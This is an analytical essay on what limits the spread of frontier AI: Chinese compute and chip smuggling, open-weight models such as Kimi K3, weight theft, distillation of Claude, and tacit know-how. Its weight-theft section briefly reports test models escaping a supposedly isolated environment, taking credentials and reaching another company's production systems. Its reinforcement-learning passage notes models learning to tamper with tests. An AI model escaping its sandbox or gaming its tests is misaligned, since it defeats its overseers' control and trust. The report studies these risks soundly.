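Satellite images provide a separate check on China's position. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. Then they used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents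 (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the largest in the world.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will keep growing, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A secret site could be larger, but a data center that size is hard to hide from satellites.

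ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent in other countries:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
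| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute Chinese models would need and got almost the same figure. Without the rented chips, the total is about 9 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts worldwide, close to Epoch AI's 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million. China has enough compute to train strong models, but dozens of developers have to share it.

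### DeepSeek's cheap training run

The best-known objection to the compute argument is based on DeepSeek's V3 model, which came close to the best American models in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months and cost about $5.6 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Many people concluded that clever engineers could make up for a shortage of chips.

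The $5.6 million covered only the final run and, as DeepSeek stated, excluded earlier research and experiments, which are among a developer's main uses for chips. Heim pointed out that DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the export controls tightened, and possibly some H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first version of the controls. DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI but far more than most companies or governments.

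V3 still showed that a skilled team could get close to the frontier with a surprisingly small final training run. A shortage of compute may even have helped. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the shift to Chinese chips with training methods that save compute and with the boom in open models. Defenders of the compute argument reply that efficient methods help everyone who learns of them. If two developers adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective compute.

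That is a good reply about who will have the best model, but a much weaker one about whether a state can reach a particular dangerous capability. An efficient method lowers the number of chips needed to reach that capability, whatever the leaders are doing. Heim accepts this and says that any given capability becomes easier to obtain over time. A shortage of compute can therefore delay a follower without permanently denying it the capability.

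### Smuggled, purchased and rented chips

A shortage of computing power also limits a state less if the state can get around export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

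Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first began with indictments and news investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server company, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, adjusted for allegations that might be wrong, and got a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by how much each might sell, and gave 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but they rely on some of the same evidence, and it is very hard to know what share of smuggling goes undetected.

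Trade statistics suggest large-scale smuggling too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Huawei got even more from a single deception. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million logic dies for Huawei through a Chinese company that hid who the customer was. Together, the dies could provide as much compute as a million H100s. Many of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese therefore contain Taiwanese logic dies, and often Korean memory.

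Smuggling on this scale is evidence that the United States can't reliably control compute, but also that Chinese companies badly need chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers wouldn't pay that if they had a good alternative. The smuggled chips also made up only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

Legal sales could have a larger effect. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than any it could legally sell there before. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Chinese government reportedly asked some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips. McGuire thinks an earlier Chinese refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was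 a negotiating tactic. But the government may simply have been willing to accept a few years of shortage to give Huawei more customers.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow. This is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Distance shouldn't matter much, though, if all the chips for a run are in the same data center. The greater weakness of renting is that the United States could ban it by changing its rules, whereas it can't recover chips already in China.

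### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

By late 2026 DeepSeek was serving large numbers of users with Huawei chips. On December 1 it published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's figures, which appear in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, show the model producing about 138 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each user. Answers typically began after about 0.3 seconds, even though the average request was extremely long. (The system had already processed 97 percent of the average input and could reuse that work.)

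This is a fast commercial service, which weakens the claim that poor software makes Huawei's chips impractical. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Only about a month earlier, Epoch AI had judged that the software was still years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel seem right about inference, at least for a developer with engineers as good as DeepSeek's.

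Training is harder, but Chinese companies have made progress there too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses an announcement by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip matched Huawei's 910C, the total would equal about 38,000 H100s. That is more than enough to show that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but it is about 3 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

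Even if each chip works well, supply is still a problem. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs." In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China. DeepSeek now plans a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips that would use about a gigawatt of power (Gerke, *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). Epoch AI's power estimates for a planned building at Horinger imply that a gigawatt could run more than half a million of these chips, but Huawei will probably make about 320,000 of them in 2026 for all its customers.

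### Whether chips are the only thing missing

DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper from December 2025, according to McGuire. Developers have some reason to exaggerate a chip shortage, since it is a convenient excuse for being behind. But Chinese companies also have reasons to play it down, because admitting to a shortage suggests to Washington that export controls are working.

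Spending is harder to interpret. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones, and he thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry who took part in the ChinaTalk interview with Heim, was less sure. He noted that chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States in 2024, which would be odd if chips were scarce, and that Chinese companies might have doubted there was enough demand. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese developers could therefore be short of money as well as chips, although a lack of chips to serve customers would itself reduce their revenue.

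Other speakers at the Beijing conference in January 2026 disagreed about how much of the gap with the United States chips explain. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, said the gap might be widening because American companies had strong models they hadn't released. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He agreed that China needed better chips, but said its researchers were very good at getting the most out of a few chips and were unwilling to take risks on entirely new approaches.

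## The case that access to finished models is the limit

A state that obtains a finished model doesn't need the chips, experiments and failed training runs that went into it. Some people in industry and government therefore think that the spread of frontier AI depends mainly on access to trained models. Anthropic makes this argument about China, writing that much of Chinese developers' rapid progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that observers wrongly take this progress as evidence that chip controls don't work. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House adviser accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

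Developing a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and copying one costs far less. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips for $64 per hour, or about $560,000 a year, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of development. Copying is also less risky because someone else has already tested the finished model, while a training run can fail, as DeepSeek's R2 did on Huawei chips.

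### Why companies publish their weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama, which used to be the standard choice.

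Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models. Moonshot AI acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3, compared with 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was larger on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3, according to the *Kimi K3* model card.

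Companies that publish their weights give away something they could sell, which Chan explains as a strategy to win users. American developers earn much more from their models, but many programmers abroad prefer a free model they can adapt and run on their own machines. Chinese cloud companies are also expanding abroad, so a popular free model may help them sell computing.

The chip shortage may be another reason Moonshot lets other companies run its model. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting other companies run its model.

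Publishing also gets a developer free engineering help. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, describes how an independent programmer took code Moonshot had published for one of K3's main calculations and made it faster on H100s. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested the changes on newer chips and added them to vLLM.

These reasons might not last. Moonshot could keep its best model private once it had enough chips to serve everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the Chinese government could restrict future releases, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

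Neither decision would affect the copies that people already have. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets anyone use the weights and accompanying code free of charge. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the difficulty of controlling open weights with the US government's attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Strong encryption spread through academic papers and free software, companies lobbied against the rules, and the government had dropped most of them by 2000.

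The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption software ran on any personal computer, while a copy of K3 is useless without very expensive hardware.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

At one byte per weight, K3 would need at least 35 H100s. Moonshot publishes it with most weights stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the 2.8 trillion weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s could hold the weights and almost nothing else (1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9).

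The real file is somewhat larger. Hyperstack measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to twelve chips. The 4-bit format stores an extra scaling number for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits.

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and K3 can handle about a million tokens at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two H200 servers, or 16 chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide uses 32 chips for one copy. The model barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have about twice as much memory as the H200.

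K3 needs this many chips mainly for their memory. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its weights divided into groups called experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, under 4 percent, are active. The chips still have to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may use different ones.

A larger group of chips can serve many users more efficiently, because each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory left for users' requests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

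The number of chips a state needs depends on how much it wants to use the model. Suppose that a 16-chip copy can handle 100 requests at once. (The real number depends on the chips, the length of the requests and how long people are willing to wait.)

| User | Requests at once | Copies | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small hacking or research team | up to 100 | 1 | 16 |
| A ministry with 20,000 staff, 5 percent using the model at a time | 1,000 | 10 | 160 |
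| A country with 10 million users, 2 percent using it at a time | 200,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 |

Many governments could buy 16 or even 160 chips without anyone noticing. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 32,000 H200s would equal roughly 40 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center.

The ministry could need as many chips as the country. If each of its 20,000 employees kept ten AI agents running all day, it would also have 200,000 requests at once. A free model removes most of the compute problem for a small team, but not for a government that wants to automate much of its work.

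Smaller models need less hardware. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion weights that would fit on two H200s at 4 bits per weight. The model beat one version of GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools but was well behind it on expert-level science.

### Stolen weights

Theft matters most for models that developers keep to themselves. A state can't download these models, and it can't distill them without being able to query them, so stealing the weights may be the only way to copy one. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought American companies had strong unreleased models.

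The standard reference on protecting weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It identifies 38 ways in which an attacker might get at a model, from bribing employees to breaking into data centers, and defines five security levels. Each level should stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
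| SL2 | Professional working alone | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The kind of operation that RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop would cost a state far less than training a frontier model. RAND judged that SL5, the highest level, wasn't yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

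Developers have improved their security since then, but mostly against weaker attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, designed mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which works because model weights are such large files. At one megabyte per second, a file the size of K3 would take 18 days to copy, and the company would have that long to notice.

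Even a leading developer can misjudge its own defenses. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Nobody was trying to steal weights, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but attackers can use similar models to look for ways into a developer's systems.

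The best-known leaks of weights didn't require a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared in confidence. Insiders can take other secrets too. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data center software to benefit China. Those files would help someone build AI infrastructure but weren't a finished model.

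The public record probably understates theft, since a spy agency that stole a model would keep quiet about it and the victim might never find out. Even so, the American government's main accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026 were about distillation. A company can distill any model it can get answers from, and doing so is much less risky than stealing the model.

### How distillation works

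After collecting the teacher model's answers, the developer usually throws out any that are wrong or badly written. The student model then goes through each remaining answer one token at a time and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 10 percent but about 0.2 if it was 80 percent, because the student then has little left to learn. Over many answers, the student comes to write like the teacher, including in how it breaks a problem into steps.

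A developer typically needs fewer examples to distill its own model than an outsider would, because it can see the probability that the model gave each possible word. If the model gave "rise" 60 percent, "grow" 30 percent and "increase" 10 percent, the developer can train the student model on all three numbers at once. An outsider usually sees only the word that the model produced.

Developers routinely distill their own models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way, and that academics commonly distill commercial models for research. The American complaint is about companies that secretly distill other developers' models in violation of the owners' terms.

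A teacher model can also help a student model learn without giving it answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the approaches that earn high scores. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so that its grades could serve as the scores. Developers can also have a teacher write thousands of new tasks for the student to practice. The student learns from its own attempts and could in principle become better than the teacher at those tasks.

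Distillation works best when the student model already has most of the ability it needs. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the trained models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests found that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and had improved little on tasks the examples didn't cover. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding examples.

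Those student models were weak by today's standards, and distillation has improved since. The capabilities that Chinese companies allegedly targeted in 2026 were reasoning, coding and using software tools, which are largely methods of working. A student model that can already write code in a language can learn from examples how to plan a long project in it. Broad knowledge of the world is much harder to pass on this way, because the developer would have to ask about each part of it.

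Chinese open models tend to be closer to the frontier in coding than in difficult science, which would fit this explanation. But this isn't strong evidence, because developers can easily check automatically whether a program works, so they can also train coding skills through reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

### The campaigns against Claude

American companies had complained about distillation well before 2026. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. DeepSeek later denied training its R1 model on reasoning examples from OpenAI. But in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

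In February 2026, Anthropic made much more specific accusations, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the activity to the companies using technical data, some of which matched individual researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

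| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

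On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' approach to developing models.

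Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

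Tian is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the alleged fraud. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and uses these cases to argue for the chip controls it already supported. Still, its attributions are detailed, and the government's advisory supports the general accusation.

### What the exchange counts leave out

Even if every number is correct, it is hard to infer how much the Chinese companies gained. An exchange might be a short question or several hours of programming. Anthropic also found that at least one network of fraudulent accounts mixed distillation with unrelated requests from ordinary customers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, adds that the figures for each company are lower bounds and cover different periods.

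Some examples are also much more useful than others. The first thousand well-chosen examples can help a strong student model a lot, while the millionth example of a familiar task may add nothing. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have been more useful than MiniMax's 13 million.

Comparisons with total training data are also inconclusive. Billions of tokens are a tiny part of the trillions a developer uses in pre-training, but post-training uses much less data and is where answers from a strong teacher help most.

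To measure the gain, a developer would have to train the same student twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the unfinished models or the rest of the training data. They can only watch the finished models improve, and SCSP warns that a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that distillation caused it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Watermarks could show that a student had trained on a teacher's output, but not how much that training improved the student. The output might also have come from public web pages.

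Chan and Fedasiuk both think distillation explains only part of China's progress. Chan points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognize as good. Fedasiuk writes that DeepSeek's R1 was efficient mainly because of a new approach to reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

Thousands of companies around the world can buy answers from the leading American models, but very few have built anything close to K3. If those answers were the main thing missing, many more companies would be near the frontier. Distillation probably saves time for companies that already have good base models, plenty of chips and skilled researchers, and helps others much less.

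### What a copied model lacks

Copies also become outdated. Moonshot reports that on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39. A state that had stolen GPT-5.5 would soon have been far behind OpenAI's customers on this kind of work, and also behind anyone who downloaded K3, which scored 42. As open models improve, a stolen model has to be very new or very specialized to be worth stealing.

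Distillation has the same weakness. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from the old one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

An outdated model can still be dangerous. If K3 can break into a poorly defended network today, it can break into an equally poorly defended one in two years, whatever newer models can do by then.

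A copied model also comes without most of the instructions for making its successor, so a state would have to work out much of the process for itself. Moonshot has published a good deal about K3's design, and its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits the new design and better training methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. But NVIDIA notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed K3's pre-training data or how it collected and labeled that data.

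LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software for training K3 further through reinforcement learning, available the day the weights came out. A state could use it to make K3 better at a particular job, such as analyzing military reports in its own language, for far less than the cost of a new model. The state would still need enough chips for the training and people who could design good tasks and scoring rules.

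Running K3 takes less expertise than one might expect. Hyperstack's copy was answering questions eleven minutes after the company started the software, on chips that the official instructions didn't list. Getting good work out of the model takes more care. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become very unstable if the surrounding software doesn't correctly return the model's earlier reasoning to it, and that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are unclear.

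How much a state is limited by access to models therefore depends on which models it can already download. Before companies published the weights of strong models, a government without its own developer either rented a good model or had none. Now any government with a few dozen chips can run K3, so a better model would help only as far as it outperforms K3. For many office tasks the difference is small, and more chips or better-trained staff would help more. Access remains the main limit where only the best closed models can do the job. On a test of writing working attacks against a web browser's code, the strongest closed models gained full control in about half of the tasks, and K3 did so in none.

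## The case that skilled people and unwritten know-how are the limit

A state that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it but can't make its successor without people who know how to train a frontier model. Some researchers therefore think governments focus too much on chips and too little on people. Johnston and Zegart (2025) make this criticism of American policy in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

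The strongest version of the argument is that only a few thousand people in the world have the necessary experience, and that much of what they know has never appeared in a paper. Nobody has an exact count. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors, so a dozen developers of that size would have a little over 4,000 such people in total. A much smaller group probably makes the hardest decisions.

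### What experienced developers know

Training code would reveal a lot about how a developer works, but developers rarely share it. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had open-source training code. Even complete code leaves out the reasons for most of the choices in it.

Many of those choices concern data. A developer starts with a huge collection of web pages, books and programs, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind of text to keep. The filter has to be strict enough to remove spam without throwing away rare but useful material. Good data preparation can make up for a model being much smaller. Stanford HAI reports that a model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B got results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and credits this to careful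 data selection.

Keeping a large training run stable takes a different kind of experience. Over several months, some of the thousands of chips will fail, and the model's error rate may suddenly jump. Engineers then have to decide quickly whether to wait, change the settings, or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and skip the data that seemed to cause the jump. A wrong choice can waste weeks of computing.

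For reinforcement learning, developers build environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the results. If a programming task gives points for passing a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model that always succeeds or always fails learns almost nothing.

The hardest skill to learn from papers may be interpreting failed experiments. When a new method doesn't help, the idea may be bad, the code may have a bug, or the test may have been too small. Researchers rarely publish failures, so someone who has seen a method fail elsewhere can save a team months.

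### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic argument about unwritten know-how in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy as words or symbols. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, since most people can do it but couldn't write instructions that would let a child succeed on the first attempt. Tacit knowledge can disappear if nobody practices it and passes it on, even when libraries preserve the explicit knowledge, so MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

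Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence begins with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicists had the basic idea by early 1943 and expected the rest to be fairly simple. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to solve engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

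MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they insisted that they still needed judgment, which they had learned by working with older designers and watching tests. Only a few dozen designers in the country were fully experienced. The designers had a reason to emphasize judgment, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But neither those who supported a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that judgment was important.

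The third body of evidence comes from countries that tried to build a bomb with outside help:

| Country | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description and diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Four years to build a close copy |
| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Five years, with a changed design |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, but little design help | About nine years |
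| Pakistan | A tested Chinese design, according to American officials | Several years to master one part of it |
| Iraq | Western equipment and weapons-related software | No bomb after about 15 years |

The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. When the leader of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain planned in 1944 for an atomic research staff of fewer than 400, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000. British scientists could list the bomb's components, but they hadn't worked on every part of the American program, so they had to rediscover how to make some components. Iraq bought much of what it needed but failed partly because it lacked skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also set its program back.

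These times are hard to interpret because they include the time spent producing the nuclear material, which required enormous factories. A country might have finished a design much sooner if it could have bought the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this and also give reasons not to exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge. The first bombs proved that the task was possible, and later programs could concentrate on approaches that had already worked. People also learned some of the same skills in civilian nuclear power.

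Both points apply even more to AI. Competitors learn what is possible from every new model, and an enormous software industry trains engineers in related skills. Moreover, four of the five countries in the table eventually got the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process down. That comparison fits their cases better than a permanent barrier does.

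### Why fighter jets became harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, the critics of Horowitz's theory, argue that copying has become harder. They reject the common view that a country which starts late can catch up cheaply by imitating the leader. They compare Germany, which matched Britain's dreadnought with a similar battleship before the First World War, with China, which a century later was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite globalization and cyber espionage.

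Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are harder to copy because they are more complex. They explain in War on the Rocks that a modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that a tiny flaw can cause the whole system to fail. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they give the example of an engine with a 0.1 percent chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They add in an interview with Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), that the know-how for such systems is spread over many people, so stolen blueprints no longer suffice. An imitator also needs a more advanced industry than it did in the age of battleships.

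This argument doesn't apply to copying a finished AI model, because a stolen copy of the weights performs exactly like the original, whereas a stolen blueprint still has to be turned into a product. It applies better to training a new model, where no one person understands every part of the process and small errors can ruin a training run. But developers can test most ideas cheaply on small models, and a model can be very useful even if it often makes mistakes. For both reasons, AI development tolerates errors better than jet engine development does. China has also since put its own engines into the J-20, its first stealth fighter, so the difficulty of making engines delayed China but didn't stop it.

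### Where AI researchers train and work

China educates a large share of the world's AI researchers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites data from MacroPolo, a former Paulson Institute think tank, showing that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate degrees. Many of them worked in the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute's finding that graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of the top researchers at American organizations. MacroPolo identified top researchers by their papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it may have missed people whose employers don't let them publish.

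The United States is still the most popular place for top AI researchers to work, but its lead has shrunk. Almost three-fifths worked there in 2019 and only two-fifths in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). Most researchers who had already moved there stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese researchers who were at American organizations in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the country and ten had returned to China.

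Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the last year. The report's detailed figures are for net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. The twelve-month average fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can also fall because more people leave, so it is weaker evidence that foreign researchers have stopped coming. The United States still has about 220,000 of the people in this dataset, so even if arrivals stopped completely, its workforce would take years to shrink much. The dataset excludes people in China, so it can't show how the Chinese workforce has changed.

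A country can have many AI researchers without producing many leading models. Stanford HAI counts about 34,000 leading AI authors and inventors in Britain and fewer than 6,000 in South Korea, but credits Britain with one notable model in 2025 and South Korea with five. (The United Arab Emirates, which is buying chips on a large scale, has about 3,000 authors and inventors.) Britain's headcount is partly misleading because Google DeepMind does much of its research in London for an American parent company. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore list control over where skilled people work among the things most states can't achieve.

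### The people who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the best test of whether China can staff a frontier developer with people it trained itself. In their first study, Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. More than half had never left China for study or work. Only 24 percent had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just a year there.

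Johnston and Zegart's Hoover Institution update (2026) covers all 356 people credited on seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 31 people who worked on all seven papers are well cited, with a median of about 1,200 citations.

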